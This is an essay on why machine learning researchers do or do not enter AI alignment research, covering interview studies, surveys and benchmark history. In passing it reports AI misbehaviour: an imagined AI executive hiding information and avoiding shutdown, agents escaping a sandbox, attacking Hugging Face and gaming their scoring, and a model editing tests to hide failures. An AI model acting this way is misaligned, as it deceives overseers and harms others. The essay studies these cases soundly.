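# Barriers to entering AI alignment research: missing benchmarks, academic standing and disagreement over goals

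## What alignment research is and who might enter it

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers disagree about whose intentions should count: the designers', the users' or society's. The problem comes from how developers build these systems. They train a modern chatbot by passing data through a neural network, an enormous collection of adjustable numbers, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour. When the output is what they want, they adjust the numbers to make similar output more likely, and they repeat this trillions of times. The resulting system can hold a conversation, but as 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, part of a career guide, explains, its developers could never directly specify how it should behave, so they can only watch what it does and adjust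 it again.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a public example of behaviour that nobody at the company wanted. It posted on X that if it could worship anyone, it would probably be Adolf Hitler, and over the next 16 hours it described fantasies of sexually assaulting public figures. Musk had been frustrated by answers he found "woke", so xAI's engineers had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. They had also told it to follow the tone and context of the user it was answering. 80,000 Hours suggests that this second instruction made a feedback loop possible, in which (presumably) an ugly post drew an ugly reply and that reply set the tone for the next post.

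Grok followed the conversation and wrote fluent, if revolting, replies, so its failure wasn't due to a lack of ability. Researchers use the word "capabilities" for what a system is able to do, and a more capable model with the same instructions could easily have done worse. Alignment concerns what a system is inclined to do with the abilities it has. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. AI safety also covers harm from a system that does exactly what its user wants, such as a chatbot that helps a would-be terrorist design a virus.

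In practice, alignment work is hard to separate from capabilities work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of passing off capability gains as safety gains, points out that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy people also tends to make it more capable. The paper contrasts this with ordinary computing, where an engineer can usually tell a faster machine from a more secure one. Someone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions may be doing alignment research, product development or both, so it is hard to say who is already in the field.

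### How the field arose

Alignment research began well outside machine learning departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without a university post, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many prominent researchers say his writings on self-improving AI and his Harry Potter fan fiction led them to join the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper that popularised the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses everything within reach, including people, to do so.

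Neither of them gave machine learning researchers much they could test in an experiment. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, came closer by describing failures that could plausibly happen in the kind of system people were already training. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might learn to switch off its own vision. In 2022, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long philosophical treatment of the danger, still referred readers to Amodei and colleagues for the problems of alignment. Also in 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. This established the subject at a leading university, though most academics still regarded it as fringe.

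Most of the work then developed outside universities. DeepMind in the early 2010s, and later OpenAI, offered researchers time and resources that universities couldn't match. Non-profits followed, among them Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Donors worried about AI risk fund much of this. Model development had also moved out of universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a hand-picked list of notable AI models, attributes 87 of those released in 2025 to industry and one to academia. So a professor who wants to study how the most advanced systems misbehave usually has to study a system that a company built and controls.

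### How many people work on it

After the Grok episode, 80,000 Hours estimated that "probably around 1,000" people were working on alignment and control, where control means keeping a system in check even if its aims turn out to be wrong. Using a broader definition that includes dangers such as a small group seizing power with the help of AI, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimated in February 2026 that only a few thousand people were working on these problems.

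Figures like these are imprecise. They usually come from listing the organisations known for safety work and estimating the staff at each, which misses university researchers who do alignment work under another name and includes staff who work on something else. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate for the companies alone. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that she found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Nobody has defined "working on safety" in a way that would make those two teams comparable, so the total is best treated as an order of magnitude.

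How small 1,000 is depends on the group it is compared with. 80,000 Hours also estimates the number of researchers working on frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, reports how many people reviewed papers for its main track in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Stanford HAI counts people with some visible output, such as a paper or a new model, in 21 countries, not including China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses employee profiles to estimate how many people in the United States design, train or deploy AI systems, a group that includes many engineers who do no research.

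| Source | People counted | Number | For each of 1,000 alignment and control workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 Hours | Researchers on frontier AI | under 10,000 | under 10 |
| NeurIPS | Main-track reviewers, 2025 | 20,518 | about 20 |
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors, 2025 (sum of 21 countries) | about 523,000 | about 520 |
| CSET | US workers developing AI, March 2026 | about 519,000 | about 520 |

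Estimates of the number of AI researchers depend heavily on the definition used. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) credits China with 30,000 AI researchers and says this dwarfs its nearest rivals, while Stanford HAI finds 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States alone. Both figures can be right only if they cover different kinds of people. The NeurIPS reviewers are probably the most useful comparison for judging who might enter alignment, since most of them could do research in a neighbouring subject. On that comparison, there is about one person in alignment for every twenty who might plausibly join.

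### Papers, reviewers and jobs

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. An author submits a paper, several reviewers score it, the author writes a rebuttal, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends acceptance or rejection to the people running the programme. NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 (about a quarter). Its chairs concede that growth has made decisions noisier, and observe that even experienced reviewers can struggle with a topic whose community of experts is still forming, which describes much of alignment research.

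Reviewers have little time, and they can quickly check a result on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems or methods). Researchers can also publish work without a benchmark result. For 2026, NeurIPS has sorted submissions into types that include theory, negative results and position papers, as FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026* describes. Some journals review submissions all year, and NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 journal papers a place at its December meeting.

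A venue here means a conference or journal whose accepted papers count towards jobs, grants and promotion. Universities and company research groups lean heavily on a candidate's record at such venues when they hire. This counting can be formal, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the science. In March 2026, after NeurIPS published rules that would have shut out institutions under US sanctions, the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would not recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*.

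Machine learning researchers post their papers online before review, and Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. Many alignment researchers post on the web forum LessWrong as well, or instead. Posting there can win them an audience within days, but it does much less to persuade a hiring committee.

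### The student and the professor

Suppose a student starting a doctorate is choosing between alignment and computer vision. She has few papers and no reputation to protect. Computer vision is the safer choice because it has plenty of supervisors who know the subject, employers who know how to read her results, and a large conference of its own, CVPR. The conference accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions in 2026, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). If she chooses alignment and it disappoints her, she will have lost a few years, but she can still use her skill in training and examining neural networks elsewhere.

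A professor who has worked on computer vision for fifteen years would have to leave much of that work behind and become a beginner again in front of her colleagues. Her students are halfway through theses on vision, she has promised her funders results in vision, and her reputation is among the people who review vision papers. If she has tenure, though, she can survive a few bad years, and she can enter alignment gradually, with one project or one new doctoral student, without announcing that she has changed fields. A senior researcher at a company might also give up a large salary.

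The two groups also influence each other. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety has become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students. In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe argued that students' demand for advisers had drawn some established language researchers into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

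The same barrier may therefore affect students and professors differently. A missing benchmark probably hurts a student more, because she needs some way to prove herself to people who don't know her work, whereas a professor could build the benchmark herself and be cited for it. Disagreement about goals may hardly trouble a student who adopts her supervisor's view of the problem, but it may seem a serious objection to a professor deciding what a whole laboratory should work on. These are guesses, and only evidence about what each group does can settle them.

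### Three claims about cause

People often present the barriers as descriptions: alignment has no clear benchmarks, it grew up outside universities, its members don't agree on what they are trying to achieve. A description can be true and keep nobody out. To explain an absence of researchers, each has to become a claim about cause:

- Because alignment has no agreed score, a researcher can't tell whether an idea has worked, or persuade a reviewer that it has, and so picks a subject where she can.
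- Because the field grew up outside universities, its work earns little credit at the venues that decide careers, and people who need the credit go elsewhere.
- Because alignment researchers disagree about the goal, a newcomer can't tell which problem is worth years of effort, and expects half the field to think her answer beside the point.

Ren and colleagues write that AI safety is poorly defined and inconsistently measured, "leading to confusion about how researchers can contribute". That may well be true, but their experiments compare the scores of AI models across benchmarks and don't examine what researchers choose to work on or why. Someone who says she stays out of alignment because it lacks benchmarks might also think the risks are remote, like her present subject, or have looked for a funded position in alignment and found none. In any of those cases, a new benchmark would not bring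 her into the field.

A proposed barrier is a real obstacle only if it meets three conditions. First, the thing said to be missing must actually be missing. "No benchmarks" is false if it means that nobody has built any, so the claim has to be narrowed, perhaps to say that the existing ones measure the wrong property or that nobody trusts them. Second, its absence must change what researchers choose to do. Their stated reasons are some evidence of this, but people are not always good at explaining their own careers, so comparing what researchers do in a field that has the thing and a similar field that lacks it gives better evidence. Third, when someone supplies it, people must enter the field and do useful work. A rush of papers under a new label doesn't meet this condition if researchers have only renamed what they were doing before.

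The effect of supplying something the field lacked, such as benchmarks, is the hardest part to judge, because other things usually change at the same time. New alignment benchmarks appeared in the same years as new funding, new jobs and ChatGPT, and any of these could have drawn people in. It is also hard to judge whether newcomers have been useful, because researchers who disagree about what alignment is for will disagree about who has helped. Any judgment about the barriers therefore depends partly on the dispute over goals.

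## What machine learning researchers say keeps them away

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field and the risks of advanced AI. According to Gates's *Interviews*, the website that collects the results, 92 of them were chosen at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and the other five came through recommendations.

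Most of the 97 researchers interviewed were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students, while only three were full professors. About two thirds worked only in universities. Almost all had already submitted a paper on another subject. The interviews are therefore weak evidence about students who have yet to choose a first field, or about professors with large laboratories to redirect.

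### What Gates asked

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked whether and when people would build AGI (artificial general intelligence), loosely described as a system able to do every job that humans now do. Gates then presented two arguments about the dangers of AI. In the first, the interviewee imagined an AI running a company, with instructions to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn instructions like these into mathematics that a system can optimise, so the AI may pursue something else. Gates asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

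The second argument was about what Gates called instrumental incentives. The imagined chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs people's approval, so it leaves some information out of the memo it gives them. It avoids being shut down because that helps with whatever else it is trying to do, even though nobody has given it a survival instinct.

Gates also asked the researchers whether they had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, and asked some of them whether they would work on alignment. A colleague then tagged the answers in the transcripts with short labels, with some help and correction from Gates. The tagging wasn't blinded, and nobody checked all of it. One person could receive contradictory tags. Over the course of the conversation, 55 people called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both.

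Gates found that 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Even these figures may overstate how much they knew. In a comment on an earlier post, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates wrote that most interviewees hadn't thought much about the world more than fifty years ahead.

### How many would work on it

Gates has answers from 55 of the 97 researchers to the question about working on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested and three already worked on it. Another 35 were tagged as not interested, though some of them had said yes because they thought the question was about safety in general and they worked on something like privacy or fairness.

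Thirteen of the 55 researchers Gates asked, or 24%, were potentially interested in working on alignment. If a quarter of NeurIPS reviewers felt the same way, that would be about 5,000 people, several times the number now working on alignment and control. But the 55 weren't a random subset of the interviewees. Gates tended not to ask people who thought AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, because the question would have frustrated them. Gates also asked it more often in later interviews, and the wording varied from "Would you work on this?" to what would have to be in place for the person or their colleagues to do so. If none of the 42 interviewees who weren't asked would have been interested, the share falls to 13%. The true figure for this sample is probably between the two. Even those who were potentially interested wouldn't necessarily change their research.

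### The reasons they gave

Almost all of the thirteen said they would first need to learn more about the problem, have a more specific research question, or have some incentive to work on it. The people who weren't interested gave different reasons.

| Reason | Who gave it | Nearest of the three barriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs to learn more about the problem | Interested | None directly |
| Needs a more specific research question | Interested | Disagreement over goals, perhaps missing benchmarks |
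| Needs incentives | Interested | Academic standing, if the incentive is credit |
| Has other priorities, interests, skills or duties | Not interested | None |
| Is not at the forefront of such research | Not interested | None |
| Would need examples of the risks in current systems | Not interested | None directly |

The wish for a specific research question comes closest to supporting one of the barriers. When a field's members disagree about its goal, they will find it hard to give a newcomer a well-defined task. A benchmark can define a task, but so can a supervisor or a good list of open problems. Someone who asked Gates for a concrete question was therefore not necessarily asking for a benchmark.

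Missing benchmarks aren't among the main reasons researchers gave. Six interviewees instead complained that AI research pays too much attention to benchmarks, or to performance generally. Gates's colleague didn't tag passing remarks like these systematically, so six is a minimum. Still, the remarks are some evidence against the view that researchers are waiting for alignment to have benchmarks.

Incentives are harder to classify because different concerns would have received the same tag. A doctoral student might mean papers that a hiring committee will value, which would support the claim about academic standing. An engineer at a company might mean permission from a manager, or money.

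The first reason uninterested researchers gave, that alignment wasn't their problem to address, has little to do with alignment in particular. A computer vision specialist would probably say the same about protein folding, because she already has a subject and would want a reason to leave it, and nobody would conclude that protein folding had a barrier to entry. The worry about not being at the forefront is more specific, because by 2022 companies were building many of the most advanced models. But that worry is about access and position, so a new benchmark would help researchers only if they could run the relevant models.

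Some researchers who asked for examples may have doubted the danger and wanted to see it before believing in it. Others may have accepted it in principle but found nothing to work on, because they experiment on existing systems. A demonstrated failure would help both groups, but only the second would need it for their research.

### Not believing in the problem

Disbelief in AGI is missing from the table largely because few of the researchers who held that view were asked about working on alignment. Gates reports that about 22% of the interviewees thought humanity would never develop AGI, most often because they couldn't see it coming from current progress. The analysis has answers about working on alignment from only about five of the people who held this view throughout, and all of them said no. All thirteen interested researchers said at some point that AGI would arrive. Believing this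 seems close to a precondition for interest in alignment, at least when someone presents alignment as a problem about AGI.

Others expected AGI but rejected the argument that it would be dangerous. Some thought that people would solve alignment in the ordinary course of building AI, since developers test their products and fix what goes wrong. Some said perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or pointed out that humans are badly aligned with each other too. Some expected designers to choose better objectives. Seventeen people volunteered that they worried more about misuse, and eleven that humanity faced larger dangers than AGI.

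These are substantive disagreements, and neither a conference track nor an agreed research agenda would resolve them. A researcher who thinks testing will catch the failures has no more reason to join if alignment gains academic prestige, unless she is choosing her subject for prestige.

But disbelief can't account for most of the refusals Gates recorded. Of the 37 people who accepted the first argument and answered the question about working on alignment, 25 weren't interested, nine were potentially interested and three were already doing it. Of the 13 who rejected the argument, four were potentially interested, about the same proportion. The second group is tiny, and Gates probably put the question to the more receptive sceptics, so belief may still make a difference.

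Some machine learning researchers may stay away from alignment because they think somebody else is dealing with it. Gates's team found that many researchers expected governments, AI companies or society to keep things under control. When Gates asked what they would change about their colleagues' beliefs, 18 of the 41 who answered said that colleagues should care more about ethics or safety, a view that researchers can easily hold without changing their own work.

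### What they did afterwards

In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action in their work.

For a single conversation with a stranger, 15% is high, but it's hard to know how much it amounts to because Gates didn't define "new action". It could have meant starting a project or mentioning the subject to a colleague. Gates also had no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed, and plenty of other AI news in 2022 might have affected those who had.

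The twelve researchers who reported a new action had either said they weren't interested in working on alignment or had no answer on record, and almost all of them had never heard of alignment before the interview. None of the thirteen interested researchers reported a new action. If those of the thirteen who replied had acted as often as the researchers who weren't interested, about three would have reported one. With so few people, this could be chance, but it suggests that stated interest is a poor guide to behaviour.

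Gates then spent more than 40 hours looking for characteristics that would predict who becomes interested, with mostly discouraging results. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. But people with a high h-index were no more likely to want to work on alignment, and age made no clear difference. Academics were slightly more interested than people in industry. Differences between subfields were so erratic that Gates advised against trusting them. Nobody corrected the statistics for the large number of relationships tested.

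The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether someone said during the interview that they had changed their mind. This is useful to an interviewer but unsurprising, since both measures are the same person's account of the same conversation. Neither a researcher's expectations about AGI nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted who would report an effect months later.

Gates came to think that interviewees had heard a more practical question than the one intended, namely whether they were free to take on a project that they understood as alignment and that related to their existing research. On this view, a recruiter should offer them a concrete problem close to their current work, rather than philosophical arguments or an invitation to start again. This approach fits the wish for a specific research question. It would also suit professors who prefer to enter alignment gradually,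 although the interviews include too few professors to test this.

In the earlier post, Gates also suggested that people with established careers have more settled views and take longer to persuade. Professors often report that their graduate students guide their research, so a recruiter might reach a professor more easily by starting with a student in her group. Gates based this on impressions from the conversations and did not measure it.

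### How opinion has changed since 2022

The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, and several of the reasons depended on what AI could do at the time. The later surveys show that beliefs changed considerably.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field built partly on Gates's work. Field used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections in 42 of the interview transcripts, then turned them into nine statements for people to agree or disagree with. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

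Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Unless many respondents skipped questions, around a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too distant to worry about. They may have been thinking of other catastrophes, or have approved of concern in principle without being concerned themselves. The 77% figure doesn't measure willingness to work on alignment.

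The answers to Field's open questions show more clearly what the doubters thought. Asked about the main misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought corporations using AI unethically were a more pressing danger than an evil AI. A third complained that a passage Field supplied offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

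Awareness appears to have grown. About 70% of the academics in Field's survey knew at least a little about the alignment problem, whereas in 2022 only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. The size of the increase is uncertain because the samples differ, and people who already cared about safety may have been more willing to answer Field's email. More specialised ideas were less well known. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term, which is the textbook name for the tendency Gates illustrated with the evasive chief executive.

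Field found that people who knew these terms were less likely to think others overstate the risk, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation for instrumental convergence was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about alignment. In a small experiment, Field also had each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, including an account of alignment by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only a large change. A short text is also a much weaker treatment than an hour's conversation.

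A far larger survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine learning researchers since 2016. Its newest results appeared in September 2026 but are based on answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

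The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the latest survey, that date moved up to 2042. Seventy-two percent wanted more or much more AI safety research.

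So the belief that AGI is impossible or absurdly remote, which kept some of Gates's interviewees from taking an interest, has probably become less common. But people who accept the risk may still rank other dangers above it. In the same survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when asked an open question. A researcher with these priorities might well want society to fund more safety work but choose to study deepfakes herself.

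A researcher might also think alignment is a serious problem but see no way to make progress on it. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem "very important", according to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on LessWrong. The commentator finds it crazy not to rank it among the most important problems in the field. The discussion also includes the mathematician Richard Hamming's old remark that a problem is important when you have a reasonable way to attack it, whatever its consequences. By Hamming's standard, a researcher could believe that misaligned AI might kill everyone and still be right to work on something else until she had a promising idea. Gates's interviewees who wanted a research question made much the same complaint.

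Opinion among well-known researchers may have moved further. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. If this division is general, arguments that persuade company researchers may be less effective at recruiting professors.

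None of these later studies reports repeating Gates's question about willingness to work on alignment. Field asked what technical researchers should be concerned about, and AI Impacts asked how much safety research society should have. Respondents could support such work in their answers without intending to do it themselves. The flawed figure of 13 out of 55 therefore applies only to early 2022, and the rise in concern since then doesn't show how many researchers are likely to join the field.

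### The examples they asked for

Some people told Gates that they would need to see the risks in current systems, and some of those risks are now visible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and game it.

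It is unclear whether this brought anyone into alignment. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of the 103 AI researchers with published papers whom the news outlet Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% preferred slower progress. The increase is weak evidence of a response to the attack, because the two surveys used different questions and samples, and with 103 people the sampling error alone is nearly ten percentage points either way. Cybernews had no earlier round to compare with.

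Some of the most public alarm came from people who already worked at AI companies and didn't need recruiting. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the companies were gambling with humanity's future, and Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, publicly agreed about the danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The attack may even have strengthened another of the reasons given in Gates's interviews. It happened inside a company's own tests, so a university researcher who felt far from the forefront in 2022 could reasonably feel further from it now.

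### Why stated reasons may not be the causes

An interviewee who says "I'd work on this if I had a specific question" is predicting her own behavior, and she loses nothing if she is wrong. The only check on such predictions in Gates's data is the follow-up, where none of the people who had expressed interest reported doing anything new. A better test would offer similar researchers different kinds of support, perhaps a concrete project for one group and a grant for another, and count how many in each group took up the offer.

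Politeness may also have shaped the answers. Gates thought that friendliness and visible academic status had helped the conversations, and compared the importance of the relationship to its importance in therapy. The researchers whose transcripts appeared in the earlier post had also been paid. Someone talking to a pleasant interviewer who clearly cares about alignment may find it easier to say "it's not my area" than "I think this is silly". If so, the interviews understate disbelief, both because Gates didn't ask some of the sceptics and because some who did answer may have been tactful.

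People can also be mistaken about their own motives. A researcher whose salary depends on making models more capable might sincerely conclude that testing will catch any problems. An interviewer would then record an objection to the argument rather than a conflict of interest. A student might blame the lack of incentives when she finds the subject dull.

Surveys of people already in alignment research have a different flaw, since everyone who answers them got past the barriers to entry. Gates's sample avoids this but includes almost nobody who seriously tried alignment research and then gave up. Those people would know best whether the lack of benchmarks or an agreed goal makes the work intolerable.

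The most serious difficulty is that 59% of the interviewees hadn't heard of AI alignment, so disputes over its goals and reviewers' doubts about its papers can't have put them off directly. Both may still have affected them indirectly. If alignment had been a normal part of university departments, with courses and sessions at the conferences these researchers attended, more of them would have come across it as students. Its weak academic standing could therefore have kept them out without their knowing it, and interviewers couldn't have discovered this by asking them why they stayed away.

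## How benchmarks bring researchers into a field

Some of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed said they would consider working on alignment if they had a more specific research question. In much of machine learning, benchmarks provide that question. Past benchmarks give some idea of whether building them for alignment would bring researchers in.

### The common task method

For its first thirty years, AI had no agreed way of telling whose work was good. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, describes rival schools whose leaders couldn't agree on what intelligence was. DARPA, the American military's research agency, gave a few of these leaders large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results and, according to a history that DARPA commissioned, relied on "atmosphere,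 body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grantees gave talks. Researchers who had studied under one of the famous professors had an advantage.

In 1985, with little money to spend on speech recognition, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed holding a competition instead. This became the common task method, which works roughly like this:

1. An organiser chooses a task, such as transcribing speech, and publishes examples with the right answers. Researchers use them to build their systems.
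2. The organiser keeps other examples back for the test and fixes a scoring rule, such as the share of words a system gets right.
3. Anyone may enter, and every system faces the same test.
4. The organiser publishes the scores in a ranking, or leaderboard. Competitors explain their methods, so the next entrant can start from the best one.
5. A researcher who beats the top score puts both numbers in a table and writes a paper around it.

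*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) includes the public leaderboard in its definition of a benchmark, along with the prediction problem, the divided data and the metric. By that definition, a dataset that someone posts online but nobody competes on isn't yet a benchmark.

DARPA's first speech contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a statistical model, an approach linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams invited, it beat the rule-based system easily, and BBN never had to win the theoretical argument with the linguists.

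Some researchers hated the contests, and one complained that it was like being back in first grade. But people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour, according to a recollection by Kenneth Church quoted in *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data used in machine learning.

### What a score saves a newcomer

A benchmark gives a newcomer a problem that its organiser has already chosen. She needn't say much about why the problem matters, since reviewers have already accepted papers on it, and she can show them her progress with a score. According to Koch and Peterson, a top benchmark score gradually became necessary, though never sufficient, for acceptance at the major machine learning venues. The speed of the feedback probably matters as much to a student, who can find out that her idea has failed without having to know an expert who can tell her.

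A benchmark also lets an established researcher try a method she already understands on another field's problem, without first mastering that field's theories or persuading its members to take her seriously. BBN did much the same with speech.

A benchmark spares newcomers work that someone else has to do. About 49,000 people in 167 countries, hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, helped build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that eventually grew to more than 14 million.

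### ImageNet

From 2010, the creators of ImageNet ran an annual contest in which a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from more than a million labelled examples. It could make five guesses for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the results and the teams that took part.

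| Year | Winner | Winner's error | Teams in the contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | 11 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 4 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 24 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 36 |

For three years the benchmark attracted few researchers, and participation fell after the first contest. Then Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network and finished almost ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. Neural networks were out of favour at the time, largely because they were hard to train. Koch and Peterson point out that the winning design was nearly identical to one from 1989. Training on graphics cards allowed the Toronto team to make their version much bigger.

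Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that without such benchmarks the field might have accepted neural networks many years later, or never. Minds began to change only after a striking result on a test that everyone understood.

The 2013 contest attracted more teams than the previous three combined, and most of them used neural networks. Participation roughly tripled in a year, even excluding at least six teams that entered only a new event, in which programs had to find every object in a picture. Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, beat the entries from Oxford and New York University with an error of 13.6%. A team made up of a self-employed person and a high-school student got 82% wrong. The organisers didn't have to decide beforehand which of them to take seriously.

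This is good evidence that a benchmark can change what researchers work on, but weaker evidence that it brings people into a field. Many of the new entrants already worked on computer vision or machine learning, and changed their method rather than their field. Google had also started a neural network laboratory in 2011 and Facebook started one in 2013, which created new jobs for people with the right skills. The timing also suggests that a benchmark attracts people once somebody has shown that the score can be improved. A new alignment benchmark could sit unused for years if nobody has an idea that works on it.

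Prize money can help attract people to a problem. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of how its customers would rate films. According to *Datasets*, 5,169 teams submitted 44,014 entries over nearly three years, and academic interest in the problem outlasted the prize.

### One student, two projects

Suppose a doctoral student has one year to produce a paper. In September she picks a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs taken in bad weather, on which the best published method gets 20% wrong. She downloads the data and the code for that method, and by October she can reproduce that result. Over the winter she tries a dozen ideas. Most fail, and she usually finds out by the next morning.

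In February one idea brings the error down to 17%. She repeats the training several times to check that the result wasn't luck, then removes parts of her method one by one to see which matter. In May she submits a paper with a table showing that her error rate is the lowest. A reviewer complains that she used only one dataset, so she runs the method on another before writing her rebuttal. The paper may be dull and the conference may still reject it, but nobody asks what she was trying to do.

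A researcher who has no benchmark, only the question "does this model want what we want?", first has to define the question. She might spend September deciding who "we" are and what it means for a neural network to want something. She could ask the model, but its answer might not be reliable because it has learned how a well-behaved assistant answers. By November, she might settle for observing whether the model cheats at programming tasks when she tells it that nobody will check.

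Writing 200 such tasks takes her until January. Then she has to decide what counts as cheating. When the model edits a test that its program has failed, it may be hiding the failure or correcting a faulty test. Two friends who read the transcripts disagree about a quarter of them. In March she finds that the model cheats on 12% of the tasks. Extra training reduces this to 3%, but she can't tell whether the model has become less inclined to cheat or has learned to recognise her tasks.

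She also submits in May. One reviewer says that cheating at programming has little to do with a model's goals. Another asks why she chose these 200 tasks. A third asks how 3% compares with earlier work, but there is no earlier work. All three points are fair, but her project may still be worth more than the one about bad weather, because another student could take her tasks and scoring rule and start next September with a number to beat. She spent her year building the benchmark she lacked, but a professor could have one student build the tasks while another tries to improve the score.

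### The case for metrics in safety research

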